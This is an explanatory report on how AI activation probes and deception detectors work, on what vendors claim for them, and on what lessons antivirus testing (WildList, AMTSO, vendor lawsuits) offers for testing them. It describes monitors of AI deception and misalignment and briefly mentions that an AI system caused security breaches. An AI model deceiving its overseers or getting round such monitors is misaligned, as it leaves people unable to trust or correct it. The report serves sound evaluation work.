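# Independent testing standards for commercial AI internal-state monitoring tools

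## What do internal-state monitors do, and what do their sellers claim?

An internal-state monitor is software that reads an AI model's internal computations while the model runs and raises an alert when they match a target, such as a request for help with a crime, a customer's home address, or a lie. A deception detector is a monitor whose stated target is lying or other deceptive behaviour by the model itself. The models are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots and the AI "agents" that carry out tasks with other software on a user's behalf. AI laboratories run these monitors on their own models. A few companies also sell them to businesses, or sell other products with very similar marketing.

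Most other monitoring works on text, meaning a model's inputs, outputs and actions, and perhaps the reasoning it writes before answering. The text of a false but plausible answer may contain no sign that it is false. The numbers inside the model may still differ between honest and dishonest answers, and a tool that reads those numbers could then detect dishonesty that the text does not show. Customers have few ways to find out whether a given product does this, because vendors seldom publish how their products work and customers rarely have a collection of known lies to test the products on.

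AI Era's *Glass-Box Security* summarises a talk in which the speaker, Hurd, proposed an equivalent of endpoint detection and response (EDR) for neural networks. EDR is security software that records activity on computers and flags or stops attacks. According to Hurd, existing defences for AI agents inspect only plain-text input and output, although detection could in principle happen at any layer of the network. The comparison matters to buyers because independent testers run antivirus and EDR products against attacks and publish the results.

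### From text to activations

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, each a short word or part of a word. It replaces every token with a list of numbers, then passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list for each token, drawing on the lists for the tokens before it, so the numbers for "bank" are different after "river" than after "savings". The model uses the top layer's list for the last token to compute a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The numbers that the layers compute are called activations.

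Llama 3.1 8B, a model that Meta lets anyone download and that two of the products below rely on, computes 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. During training, these numbers took on whatever roles helped the model predict text, rather than meanings chosen by programmers. A single number rarely corresponds to anything a person could name, but combinations of them often do.

Reading activations takes little extra compute if the model is already running, because the model has already computed them. Having a second language model review every exchange can double the compute. But an activation monitor has to run where the model runs. A customer who rents a closed model over the internet receives text, sometimes with token probabilities, but no activations.

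### From activations to an alert

The usual reader is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to predict a property such as "this answer is deceptive". Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the baseline method: collect examples with known labels, record one layer's activations for each, and fit a logistic regression. A logistic regression multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

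z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations, and the weights w₁ to wₙ and the offset b are learned in training. The output p is the score.

Suppose a model had only three activations per token, and training gave the probe weights of 0.8, −0.5 and 1.2 and an offset of −1.5. An answer with activations 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5 yields z = 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.6 − 1.5 = 1.2, a score of about 0.77. Another answer, with activations 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5, yields z = −1.0, a score of about 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor raises an alert for the first answer but not the second. With a threshold of 0.8, the same probe raises no alert for either answer.

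Real systems add steps. A probe that scores every token needs a rule, such as taking the average or the maximum, to combine a few hundred scores into one verdict on the answer. The choice of rule can change which answers the monitor flags. Tillman and Mossing also studied "prompted probing", which adds a description of the monitoring task to the model's prompt before the probe reads the activations. Other systems run the probe on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list, mostly zeros, whose entries tend to match recognisable concepts.

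A high score from a probe does not prove that the model uses the information the probe detects. In an example from Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, a probe reads layer 8 of a model processing "This movie was terrible" and predicts negative sentiment with 98% confidence. The prediction shows only that the information is present in that layer. A deception detector could also learn the wrong pattern. If the lies in its training examples were mostly about money and the honest answers mostly about geography, it could learn to recognise talk of money, and its alerts would still be labelled "deception".

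### Counting the errors

If a detector is tested on 100 lies and 1,000 honest answers, and it flags 90 of the lies and 20 of the honest answers, it has 90 true positives and 20 false positives. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of bad cases that the detector flags, here 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 90 out of 110, or about 82%. Unlike the two rates, precision falls as lies become rarer in the traffic.

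A true positive rate on its own is almost useless to a buyer, since a detector that flags everything scores 100%. AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random bad case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two lies score 0.9 and 0.6 and two honest answers score 0.7 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in three of the four pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. However, AUROC doesn't measure how the product performs at the threshold its owner sets. Some vendors instead report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which does depend on a threshold.

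### What the products read

The word "internal" has a broad meaning in this market. Realm Labs, a company founded in 2023 and based in Sunnyvale, California, sells a product called Prism for what it calls "internal observability". According to NSFOCUS's *RSAC 2026 Innovation Sandbox* (2026), which quotes Realm's white paper, the term covers attention patterns, chain of thought and token probabilities. Attention patterns record which earlier tokens influence each new one. The model computes them inside its layers, so a tool needs access to the running model to read them. A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out, so any text-only monitor that receives it can read it. Token probabilities are the network's final output before it picks a word, and some providers give them to customers along with the text. A tool could therefore fit the white paper's description by reading only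 the written reasoning and the probabilities, without reading any activations in the middle layers.

In its blog, again as NSFOCUS quotes it, Realm goes further and claims to find the regions of a model that store harmful information and to watch for queries that reach them. That sounds like reading activations, but Realm's public documents give little detail about how the product works. NSFOCUS guesses that the method is close to a linear probe, but concedes that it has no direct evidence. The guess is informed, since NSFOCUS is a security vendor and built something similar in 2024. In that work, it reports, a model's internal state separated yes-cases from no-cases after about 30% of the layers. NSFOCUS also points out that Prism probably works best with open models, because closed ones do not expose their internal state.

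Realm offers thin evidence. In its promotional video, the prompt "I want to kill a child" raises the readings for violence, self-harm and refusal. The readings fall when the word "process" is added, which makes the sentence a programmer's routine remark about stopping a program. NSFOCUS takes this as a display of the method's advantages. But a competent language model could tell the two sentences apart from the text alone, so the video doesn't show where the readings come from. It is also unclear why a threat against somebody else should register as self-harm. Realm also ran a public contest to break through a chatbot's four layers of defence. By 17 October 2025, more than 100 participants had made over 2,000 attempts, and Realm reported that nobody had got past the fourth layer. This is some evidence of resistance to attack, but it doesn't show how many harmless requests the defences blocked.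 In the title of its post, Realm also credits "Realm Guard", which sounds more like the company's firewall than like Prism.

A company profile, *Realm Labs* (2026), describes the firewall, OmniGuard, as a filter for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into dropping its restrictions) and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that the model reads). It does not claim that OmniGuard reads activations. AI software compiled the profile without human checking, so it deserves caution, but like NSFOCUS, it lists no peer-reviewed paper, independent benchmark or outside audit behind Realm's claim to inspect a model's reasoning. A startup listing from F4 Fund uses a third name, "Deep Neural Inspection", and says only that the technology provides "visibility into AI systems". Realm's founder, Saurabh Shintre, promotes the technology for security uses. The blurb for a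 SecuritySenses interview, *Securing AI from within with Saurabh Shintre*, promises to explain how watching a model's internals improves the detection of prompt injection.

Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting neural networks, has published far more. Its *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that the Japanese internet company Rakuten uses to detect personal data in messages to its AI agents, so that it can filter the data out before further processing. Each message goes through Llama 3.1 8B in chunks of at most 128 tokens. A sparse autoencoder turns the 4,096 activations at layer 12 into 32,768 features, and a classifier then labels each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. The companies trained the probes on synthetic messages because real personal data was too sensitive to train on, then tested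 them on real messages.

The best probe reached an F1 score of 96%, against 51% when the researchers asked the same Llama model to find the personal data. It cost 10 to 500 times less than larger language models that did the job about as well. Goodfire also reports that a smaller conventional model, fine-tuned for the task, matched the probe at marking the exact extent of each item and beat it under a looser standard. The companies produced these figures themselves, partly from customer data that outsiders cannot inspect, but a tester could rebuild the method from the description.

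Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes the company's other product, Silico, as a tool for understanding and debugging models. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* gives the price for enterprise customers as $1,000 per seat per month. Silico is not an alarm system. A researcher might well use it to build a deception detector, but would then have to show that the detector worked.

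The security company Zenity has a probe that closely follows the standard design. Its research arm, Zenity Labs, feeds each prompt into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, collects the activations and runs a logistic regression on them. The probe classifies the prompt as malicious if the score is above 0.5.

The Rakuten and Zenity probes both read the activations of a "sidecar", a small model that runs beside the one doing the customer's work. This is sensible for detecting personal data and malicious prompts, which are in the text whichever model processes it. Deception is different because it depends on what the main model computed when it produced its words, and the sidecar receives only the words. The sidecar is therefore a text-only monitor of the main model, and a good score on personal data or malicious prompts gives no reason to expect that it would detect deception. A buyer who is told that a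 product reads activations still has to ask which model's activations it reads.

RAIDS AI launched in January 2026 with a promise to detect "rogue AI behaviour" in real time, which SecurityBrief UK's *RAIDS AI launches real-time rogue AI behaviour monitor* (2026) explains as flagging deviations in an AI system's performance. It does not claim to read activations, and its AWS marketplace listing, *RAIDS*, states that the platform works "without requiring access to model internals". A model that lies consistently may not deviate from its own baseline, so the monitor could miss it, though a hurried buyer could easily take "rogue AI behaviour" to include lying.

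| Product | What it reads, by published descriptions | What it is for | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realm OmniGuard | Text, audio, images, video | Blocking harmful content, jailbreaks, prompt injection | Public demonstration page |
| Realm Prism | Attention patterns, written reasoning, token probabilities; "regions" of the model | Spotting harmful requests and hallucinations | Promotional video; possibly the company's contest |
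| Realm "Deep Neural Inspection" | Unexplained | Flagging policy violations and threats | None found |
| Goodfire's probes at Rakuten | Activations of a sidecar model | Finding personal data in user messages | Detailed account by the two companies |
| Goodfire Silico | Model internals | Research and debugging | No detection results found |
| Zenity's probe | Activations of a sidecar model | Flagging malicious prompts | The company's own account |
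| RAIDS AI | Behaviour from outside the model | Flagging deviations from a baseline | Company statements |

In these published descriptions, no vendor explicitly claims to detect deception by the model. As of early December 2026, no independent test of a vendor's deception claim had come to light, though one could have been done privately for a single customer. Vendors publicly offer detection of bad requests and sensitive data, often under slogans about seeing how a model thinks, and those slogans encourage buyers to expect a lie detector.

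Researchers are also working on a more open design. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) reports on GAVEL, a method that breaks activation patterns into small elements such as "create content" and "personal information". Users can combine these into logical rules that detect, for instance, the writing of a phishing message. GAVEL is modeled on Snort and YARA, open rule formats that defenders use to share descriptions of network attacks and malware. Outsiders could inspect a GAVEL rule in a way they cannot inspect Prism, though GAVEL was still a research project in July 2026.

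AI laboratories are in a better position than any vendor because they hold the models and can read the activations of the system they are worried about. Zenity Labs names Anthropic and Google as companies that run probes in production. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) places activation probes at "layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, beneath a model that reviews cases, an agent that investigates them, a further automated investigation and finally human responders. A fairly high false positive rate may be tolerable there because a probe's alert can lead to further review, but a product that blocks a customer's request based on one score has less room for error.

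OpenAI tests this system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, but it is evaluating its own product. Buying outside expertise would not necessarily make the testing independent. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders spoke several times with Goodfire in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. Anthropic is already one of Goodfire's backers.

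## How did antivirus products come to be tested by third parties?

Antivirus buyers in the early 1990s, much like buyers of internal-state monitors today, had difficulty checking vendors' claims. Doing so required a supply of live, correctly identified viruses, which hardly anyone outside the industry had. Magazine reviewers tested products for buyers, with mixed results. Harley (2017), in *The (testing) world turned upside down*, recalls journalists, academics and would-be hackers reviewing products by methods that were often misconceived and sometimes deceptive. Harley worked for the antivirus vendor ESET, so he was not a neutral party. In 1993 a trade magazine listed the usual tricks, such as skipping any function that the favoured product lacked or performed badly. It also mentioned a review that had rated one product the best on the market even though its false alarms made it unusable.

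Reviewers usually counted how many infected files an antivirus product recognised in a private collection. Gordon's *What is Wild?* (about 1997) criticises this method because most of the more than 10,000 viruses that existed by then were "zoo" viruses, which were found only in collections and had little chance of spreading. A product that recognised 9,900 of 10,000 viruses would look excellent even if the 100 it missed were the ones infecting people's computers.

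### The WildList

Virus Bulletin, a British magazine, made the first reasoned attempt to test against viruses "in the wild", meaning those that were spreading. It assembled a test set from incident reports and researchers' opinions. Joe Wells then extended the idea worldwide with the WildList. Volunteers, mostly from the antivirus industry, reported the viruses they had encountered. Viruses reported by two or more volunteers went on the main list, and those reported by only one went on a supplement. Anyone reporting a virus for the first time also had to send a sample, because vendors gave different names to the same virus and sometimes gave the same name to different viruses.

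Certification schemes adopted the WildList. The National Computer Security Association (NCSA), an American company whose testing business later became ICSA Labs, had been certifying antivirus products since 1992, and by 1997 it required them to detect every virus on the main list. To earn Virus Bulletin's VB100 award, a product had to detect the whole WildList without any false alarms, according to *big brands slip up in antivirus tests* (2007).

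With a common list, a pass from one laboratory meant roughly the same as a pass from another, and buyers could see whether a vendor kept passing over the years. But vendors could also easily prepare for the tests. To give them time to catch up, the NCSA tested against a list that was two months old, and a rival scheme called Checkmark used one that was three months old. Hughes's *Real-time WildList* describes how the samples, a set called WildCore, went to vendors as well as testers. At a workshop covered by Virus Bulletin (2007), Myles Jordan of Microsoft said that the industry clung to the WildList because tests based on it were easy to pass.

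That criticism was too harsh, at least on the evidence of December 2007, when 17 of 32 products failed the VB100. Kaspersky's product missed one virus, CA's home product missed 40, and a PC Tools product detected everything but raised two false alarms. Although vendors could see the list of viruses beforehand, buyers could still use the results to see which vendors kept up with known viruses. Virus Bulletin's *The wild WildList* (2007) defended the list on similar grounds, arguing that a definable standard had improved detection across the industry. Such a test cannot measure how a product handles a virus its maker has never seen.

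By then the WildList also covered very little of the new malware. Marx and Dessmann (2007), in *The WildList is Dead, Long Live the WildList!*, reported that their German laboratory, AV-Test, was receiving about 225,000 new malware files a month, up from 10,000 at the end of 2004. The WildList was gaining about 20 entries a month. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the gap, because many of the files were variants of one another. But the list admitted only malware that copied itself, which excluded Trojans, and these made up 83% of the new malware that one vendor found in the first half of 2007. Only 11 of the 84 reporters named on the list in May 2007 had reported anything, and the list described what had been spreading 40 to 70 days earlier.

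Marx and Dessmann also wrote that the list's owner had an incentive to keep the test easy, because it sold certifications and an easier test would attract more buyers. Vendors' employees, who filed most of the reports, might also leave out viruses that their own products missed, though Marx and Dessmann called this pure speculation. In August 2011, the WildList Organization released an extended list, which according to Cyren dropped the requirement that malware copy itself.

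### From stored files to running products

Dedicated testing laboratories, including AV-Test and AV-Comparatives, had meanwhile taken over much of the work from magazines. AV-Comparatives began publishing regular results from Innsbruck in 2004. According to the lab's *Anniversary Report 2004-2023* (2024), co-founder Andreas Clementi had encountered a computer virus in 1993 and found the magazines' tests contradictory. MRG Effitas followed in 2009, and SE Labs came later. *Q4 2018 Endpoint Protection Test Plan*, by Edwards, Dumitrascu and colleagues (2018), describes SE Labs' separate tests of products for enterprises, small businesses and consumers.

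AV-Comparatives started with a static test. It had each product scan a collection of malware files, without running them or connecting to the internet, and counted how many the product recognised. This test is cheap and easy to repeat, but it doesn't measure the other ways modern products may stop malware, such as blocking the web address a file comes from, looking the file up on the vendor's servers, or letting it start and stopping it when it misbehaves.

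*Best Practices for Dynamic Testing* (2016), from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a body of vendors and testers, defines a dynamic test as one in which the tester exposes a computer to a live threat, for instance by trying to run the malware. In whole-product testing, the tester leaves all the product's layers switched on and lets the threat arrive by a normal route, such as a download or an email. The result shows whether the product would have protected the user, but it may not reveal which layer stopped the threat. AV-Comparatives introduced a test of this kind in 2009.

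Lajsz (2022), in *MRG Effitas Test Plan for Q2 2022 360 Degree Assessment and Certification*, shows what the procedure involves. The laboratory makes identical copies of one Windows machine and installs a different product on each, normally with default settings. It downloads a malicious file through an ordinary browser and runs it. If the product doesn't stop the file, the laboratory tries again 24 hours later. Each case ends in one of five categories:

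| Result | What happened |
|---|---|
| Blocked | The product stopped the download or blocked its web address |
| Behaviour blocked | The product stopped the file when it ran, or held it and warned the user |
| Detected | The product raised an alert but let the file run |
| Blocked in 24h | The product failed at first and blocked the file on the retest |
| Missed | The product failed to block the file both times |

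A deception detector that only raises alerts could score no higher than "Detected" on this scale. The tester has to decide before the test starts whether that should count as a success, which depends on what happens after the alert.

Dynamic testing takes a lot of resources because every case needs a clean machine. Harley and Bridwell (2011), in *Daze of Whine and Neuroses (But Testing Is FINE)*, complain that many magazines and testers had adopted the phrase "real-world testing" without doing the work needed for sound results, such as validating samples and running enough of them. Harley's *Insider's Guide to Comparative Anti-Virus Reviews* describes a public comparison at the LinuxWorld conference in August 2007 that used only 18 samples, so each miss lowered a product's score by more than five percentage points.

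### Working samples and false alarms

A file in a malware collection may be corrupted, harmless or unable to run on the test machine. A product that ignores such a file has made no mistake, but a careless tester will record a miss. AV-Test's *Test strategies and common mistakes* (2007) therefore tells testers to check every file before it enters a test. A tester can check a true virus by letting it infect some clean files and seeing whether the copies work, but doing this properly takes skill and time. Gordon visited the NCSA's laboratory because some NCSA-certified products had failed the certification criteria in her own tests. At the time, the laboratory had replicated only six of the polymorphic viruses (those that change their appearance each time they spread) in its test set.

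MRG Effitas checks each sample by first running it on a clean machine with no protection. If the malware works, the laboratory saves it on a server that replays the same file to every product. Vendors can usually dispute a sample's validity after the test. Malware testers have a fairly firm ground truth because they can watch what a program does to an unprotected computer. Testers of deception detectors have no check as simple, since a model's false answer may be a lie or a mistake.

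The antivirus industry has long held that simulated attacks are poor substitutes for real ones. Harley cites an open letter from 2000 about programs that imitated viruses without being viruses. A test that uses such programs rewards products for flagging something harmless and penalises those that correctly leave it alone.

Antivirus products rely partly on heuristics, rules of thumb for spotting suspicious files. False positive tests became standard because a vendor can raise its detection rate by making these heuristics more sensitive. AV-Comparatives added false alarm tests so that this would no longer inflate scores. MRG Effitas runs harmless programs through every product and records which programs each product blocks. A product failed the VB100 if it raised a single false alarm. AMTSO itself now certifies scanning engines for use on websites that check a file with many products at once.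 The certificate covers false positives as well as detection, and the laboratory runs two more unannounced tests during the year, which makes it harder for a vendor to tune an engine for a known date.

### AMTSO and its critics

AMTSO grew out of the 2007 International Antivirus Testing Workshop in Reykjavik, where researchers from almost all the antivirus companies met a few testers to argue about methods. After further discussion at two industry conferences, more than 40 people worked out the details in Bilbao in January 2008. Virus Bulletin's *New security software testing standards body formed* (2008) announced the founding that February, though Harley and Bridwell date the formal founding to May. In October AMTSO approved its first two documents, on testing principles and dynamic testing. The catalogue in AMTSO's *Documents* has since grown to cover false positives, performance and,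 from September 2026, products that protect AI agents.

Critics objected that vendors were helping to write the rules for judging vendors. Harley and Bridwell report that some testers called colleagues who cooperated "the vendors' pets". Critics also suspected that AMTSO would tilt tests towards the technologies its members already sold. Five vendor researchers replied in Securelist's *Testing and Accountability* that people who understand malware mostly work for vendors, because that's where the jobs are. This is true, and it explains why AMTSO needed them, but it doesn't show that their employers' interests had no influence on the rules.

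AMTSO's rules give testers some protection. According to AMTSO, testers elect two board members each year and all other members elect two. Academics, journalists, regulators and corporate buyers may join, but those who can vote do so in the same group as the vendors. Companies pay annual fees of $1,000 to $15,000 depending on revenue, with a discount for very small new members.

### The Testing Protocol Standard

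AMTSO published only advice for its first decade. In May 2017 its members approved a draft standard, which Jacob (2017), in *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards*, linked to several recent controversies over published tests. They adopted version 1.0 of the *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2018) on 22 May 2018, and a lawsuit over it soon followed. The current version is 1.3. Version 1.2 (AMTSO, 2019), which contains the full procedure, lists 15 working group members. Ten worked for vendors and two for testing laboratories, AV-Comparatives and SE Labs.

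The process starts with public notice. The tester sends its test plan to every vendor whose product it may include, or posts the plan on AMTSO's website. It must do this between two months and five business days before the test begins, and AMTSO counts only Monday to Thursday as business days. According to AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026), the notice went out on Wednesday 20 May and the test started on Tuesday 26 May. That is fewer than five business days by the 2019 definition, even counting both dates. AMTSO nevertheless confirmed that the test complied with version 1.3, which may set a shorter minimum.

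The tester has to state in the test plan the purpose of the test, the types of product and threat, the test environment, the policy on versions and settings, and the scoring. The tester must also explain where the samples come from and how it will validate them. Vendors should learn enough to see why the samples are relevant without being able to influence the result. Under the Standard, it is unfair to show samples in advance to some vendors and not others. A vendor can ask to stay out of a public test, and the tester may refuse unless the test plan offers an opt-out.

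Each vendor then decides whether to become a "participant". Participants must tell the tester about any feature they designed to prevent accurate testing, or that they know has that effect. They must also disclose any material difference between the product under test and the one customers get. AMTSO calls a product built to do well in a test a "golden sample". In return for these disclosures, participants may check how the tester has configured their product and may comment publicly on the results. The tester cannot charge extra for this status. Vendors who decline it are classed as "included" and may comment only on why they declined.

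Most vendors seem to decline participant status. Only two of the eight vendors in the 2026 MRG Effitas test were participants, and AMTSO's *AppEsteem UwS Handling Certification 2024 (series)* (2024) lists five participants and 19 included vendors. Only participants must disclose golden samples, although no vendor may change a product during a test to affect the result.

During the test, the tester must treat all products equally, whoever commissioned the work. If something looks badly wrong, such as a detection rate falling from 90% to zero in a month, the tester has to contact the vendor before declaring the product defective. Vendors can comment in two phases, one that opens with the notice and one after the test. AMTSO moderates the comments and publishes them on its website, and the tester may reply once to each.

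The Standard lets testers choose whether to offer a process for disputing individual results. A tester may open it to everyone, to participants only, or only to clients who pay for consultancy, as long as it specifies which in the test plan. The tester must keep its logs until all disputes are over. If only some vendors could dispute their results, the tester must state this clearly beside the scores in its report.

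Finally, an AMTSO assessor checks the paperwork and publishes a compliance report. AMTSO's (2025) report on an MRG Effitas test lists 49 criteria, from valid contact details to disclosure of funding, and confirms compliance. It also records that, after the dispute phase, Trend Micro objected to the choice of product and asked to be left out under the tester's opt-out policy. MRG Effitas agreed, and the final test report covered seven vendors. The compliance report does not include the score of Trend Micro's product. If vendors can leave after they have seen their results, the published table may make the remaining vendors look better than they should.

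These rules all govern how testers and vendors deal with each other. The Standard states that it doesn't assure the accuracy of results, and AMTSO's confirmation is not an endorsement of the test or any product. The tester still chooses which samples to use, how many to use, what counts as detection and where to set the pass mark. The Standard doesn't require a false positive test. A laboratory could comply fully and still run a test too small or too easy to be informative. AMTSO doesn't confirm private tests, whose results neither the tester nor the vendors intend to publish.

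### Who pays

Much of the money for antivirus testing comes from the vendors whose products are tested. They pay entry and certification fees, commission private tests, and buy consulting to help them understand their results. Magazines also commission tests, and some laboratories receive public money. AV-Comparatives lists the Austrian state, the European Union and the University of Innsbruck among its supporters, but it also runs private tests for vendors. Its anniversary report includes congratulations from six vendors whose products it has tested since 2004, which shows how close testers and vendors are but is not evidence of bias.

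Harley describes a laboratory that made vendors pay to see the full report, to correct errors and to obtain the malware they had supposedly missed. Those who paid had to sign an agreement that all but barred them from criticising the test in public. Paid disputes can distort the results even if the tester is honest. Vendors have reason to challenge only the errors that hurt them, so the scores of those who pay will rise, while the rest are still marked down for bad samples.

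The Standard deals with the conflict of interest mainly by requiring disclosure. Reports must state how the tester funded the work, what other services it sells to vendors and any material conflicts on either side. As a further safeguard, laboratories publish their methods, and AV-Comparatives also invites vendors and journalists to watch tests in progress. Vendors still pay for the tests. The virus researcher Vesselin Bontchev, whom Harley quotes, would have the users of a test pay instead. Harley agrees in principle but doubts that this would work, because although some large companies might buy reports, the general public would not.

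## What did vendors and testers fight over?

By 2016 some newer antivirus vendors were arguing that the established laboratories' tests favoured older products. The best known, Cylance and CrowdStrike, relied mainly on machine learning, which estimates from a file's characteristics whether it is malicious, instead of checking it against a list of known malware. Cylance maintained that the older products scored 100% because laboratories tested them on malware the products already recognised. BlackBerry's *The Hidden Cost of Pay to Play AV Testing* (2016), a post from Cylance's blog, also accused older vendors of colluding with some laboratories. The older vendors replied that Cylance avoided any test it did not control.

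Each side won the tests it commissioned. In June 2016 Sophos, an established British vendor, asked MRG Effitas to compare its product with Cylance's on malware that was minutes old. Sophos blocked 97% and Cylance 91%. In February 2017 Cylance published a comparison by AV-Test in which its product detected 97% of new malware, while five unnamed rivals averaged 42%. The results differed so much largely because Cylance's test removed some of the rivals' defences.

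### Switching off layers

Sophos' *Thoughts on comparative testing* (2016) describes a demonstration that Cylance gave at industry events, in which its product easily beat its competitors'. At one event in Las Vegas, a Sophos customer asked to see how Cylance had configured the Sophos product and found that important default protections were off. When Cylance turned them on and repeated the test, Sophos won. Other vendors had told Sophos of similar demonstrations. This is a competitor's account, and Cylance in turn accused others of "smoke and mirrors".

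Cylance openly removed layers of protection in its AV-Test comparison and defended doing so. Skipper (2017) writes in *Real-World AV Testing With Integrity* that he worked out three tests with the laboratory on Cylance's behalf. The "holiday test" imitated an employee who returns from a week away and meets new malware before the computer has updated. AV-Test froze each product for seven days, kept it offline and ran 100 malicious files that had appeared in the meantime. In the second test, the laboratory wrote its own programs to imitate attacks and ran them first offline and then online. In the third, it turned off the filters that block known malicious web addresses, so that products had to judge the downloaded file itself.

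*Antivirus Testing for Real World Failure* (Gottlieb, 2017), a guest post on Cylance's blog, gives the best argument for such tests. Gottlieb, a consultant, describes a client where ransomware infected machines whose antivirus updates were a week old, even though the machines were connected to the company network. Up-to-date machines had blocked the same malware. He estimates that about 10% of a typical company's machines are a week behind. He also ran 100 new ransomware files against a copy of Cylance's product that had been offline for almost six months, and it blocked them all. But he does not report running any harmless files, so the product's false positive rate in that state is unknown.

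AMTSO objected that turning off products' capabilities biases a comparison of how they perform in real use. It also considered a test unfair if vendors could not check how the tester had configured their products. Cylance's comparison did not name its rivals, so they could not publicly contest their results.

The usefulness of the holiday test depends on how often its conditions occur. Suppose product A stops 97% of new malware in any condition, while product B stops 99% when it is connected and up to date but only 42% when it is offline and out of date. If a tenth of a company's machines are offline and out of date, B stops 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 42, or about 93%, and A is the better choice. If only one machine in fifty is, B stops about 98% and is slightly better. A buyer therefore needs both results and an estimate of how common each condition is, so a tester who publishes only the offline figure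 hasn't given buyers enough information to choose.

Older vendors sometimes wanted offline tests too. For the *Advanced Endpoint Protection Test*, Bitdefender asked AV-Comparatives to revive an old test of protection against unknown malware without an internet connection. The laboratory enabled every Bitdefender feature and set CrowdStrike's product to maximum, but left Cylance's and several others at their defaults. Such choices can affect which product wins even when no layer of protection is turned off. The laboratory also corrected Bitdefender's results after Bitdefender fixed a bug.

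### New malware, broken malware and do-it-yourself tests

Cylance's *The Truth on Broken Samples* (2017) objects to ordinary malware collections. If testers choose files because antivirus products have already flagged them, those products will score well. Attackers evade detection by "packing" their malware, which means compressing or encrypting a program so that the file looks different but still runs. Cylance downloaded files that at least ten antivirus products had detected, packed them automatically, and gave the packed files to potential customers to use in their own product comparisons.

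SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry* recounts an Ars Technica story about an engineer who tested several products on 48 files from Cylance. Cylance's product flagged all 48, while its competitors' products flagged fewer. The engineer grew suspicious of nine files, and further analysis found that seven were not functional malware. Cylance replied that packing had accidentally broken them and that it now checked every file before sharing it.

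SecurityWeek reports a false positive rate of about 14.5%, but it gets this by dividing seven by all 48 files rather than by the number of harmless ones. If the other 41 were genuine, Cylance's precision was about 85%, and it flagged every harmless file in the set, although seven files are far too few to estimate a rate. Broken malware still contains malicious code, so flagging it may do a customer little harm. But the competitors that ignored it were correct, and the engineer's first results counted this against them. Cylance's product may also have been reacting to the packing rather than to anything the files could do. A test using only packed malware could not have revealed this, but including packed harmless programs would have been an easy way to check.

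Competitors were scathing about Cylance. Luis Corrons of PandaLabs said that the company blocked independent comparisons unless it could impose its own method, and then gave customers a preselected set of files. An anonymous tester told SecurityWeek he believed that most laboratories gathered threats through their own monitoring and did not rely on files from vendors or shared collections. If so, Cylance's complaint about familiar malware applied to fewer tests than the company suggested. Of those who commented, only Vikram Phatak, chief executive of the American testing company NSS Labs, thought Cylance's approach was sound, though poorly executed.

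Cylance's advice to customers was "test for yourself". This is appealing because a company can test a product on its own machines and settings, and nobody can pay it to favour a vendor. John Shaw of Sophos answered that a single customer could hardly run a realistic test large enough to be statistically meaningful. The engineer would have reached the wrong conclusion if he had trusted the files, which supports Shaw's view. A customer testing a deception detector on lies supplied by its vendor would face the same risk, and would find bad examples harder to notice.

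### CrowdStrike sues NSS Labs

NSS Labs, based in Austin, Texas, sold private tests to vendors and also ran public group tests, for which it charged readers rather than vendors. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware described its dispute with CrowdStrike in *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.* In April 2016 CrowdStrike hired NSS to test its Falcon product privately. CrowdStrike considered the results inaccurate, and a second round of testing did not resolve the disagreement. In January 2017, while the companies were discussing a third round, NSS announced that it would also include Falcon in a public test.

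CrowdStrike refused to take part. NSS then obtained Falcon through Constellation, which CyberScoop's *How a failed lawsuit trailed CrowdStrike into the RSA Conference* (2017) identifies as a software reseller. CrowdStrike called this "a sham transaction". On 10 February it sued to stop NSS from releasing its report four days later at the RSA Conference, a large security trade event.

The court refused to block the report the day before the conference opened. It found no sign that NSS had used confidential information from the private tests. NSS had also treated Falcon as a black box, recording how it responded to attacks without disclosing how it worked, so the report contained no trade secrets. If the report was wrong, CrowdStrike could say so publicly, and readers would benefit from the exchange. The judge also worried that NSS's business would be at risk if any vendor that disputed a test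 could have the results suppressed.

NSS published its report on 14 February. According to Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike's Effort to Block Industry Report Fails*, Falcon came 12th of 13 products and received the lowest rating, "caution". Cylance came third, and Cylance (2017) thanked NSS for "independently proving what our customers have been saying for years". CrowdStrike did enter another public test. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test March 2017* (2017) reports 125 false alarms by Falcon, though the laboratory noted that many, such as those on game files, would hardly matter on a corporate network.

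CrowdStrike claimed that NSS had tested Falcon with all its prevention features off. NSS replied that the test was incomplete because CrowdStrike had remotely disabled the product partway through. In SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike responds to NSS Labs lawsuit over product testing*, Phatak adds that Falcon had stopped some attacks, which it could not have done with every prevention feature off. This is a good argument against CrowdStrike's claim, but some of the features could still have been off.

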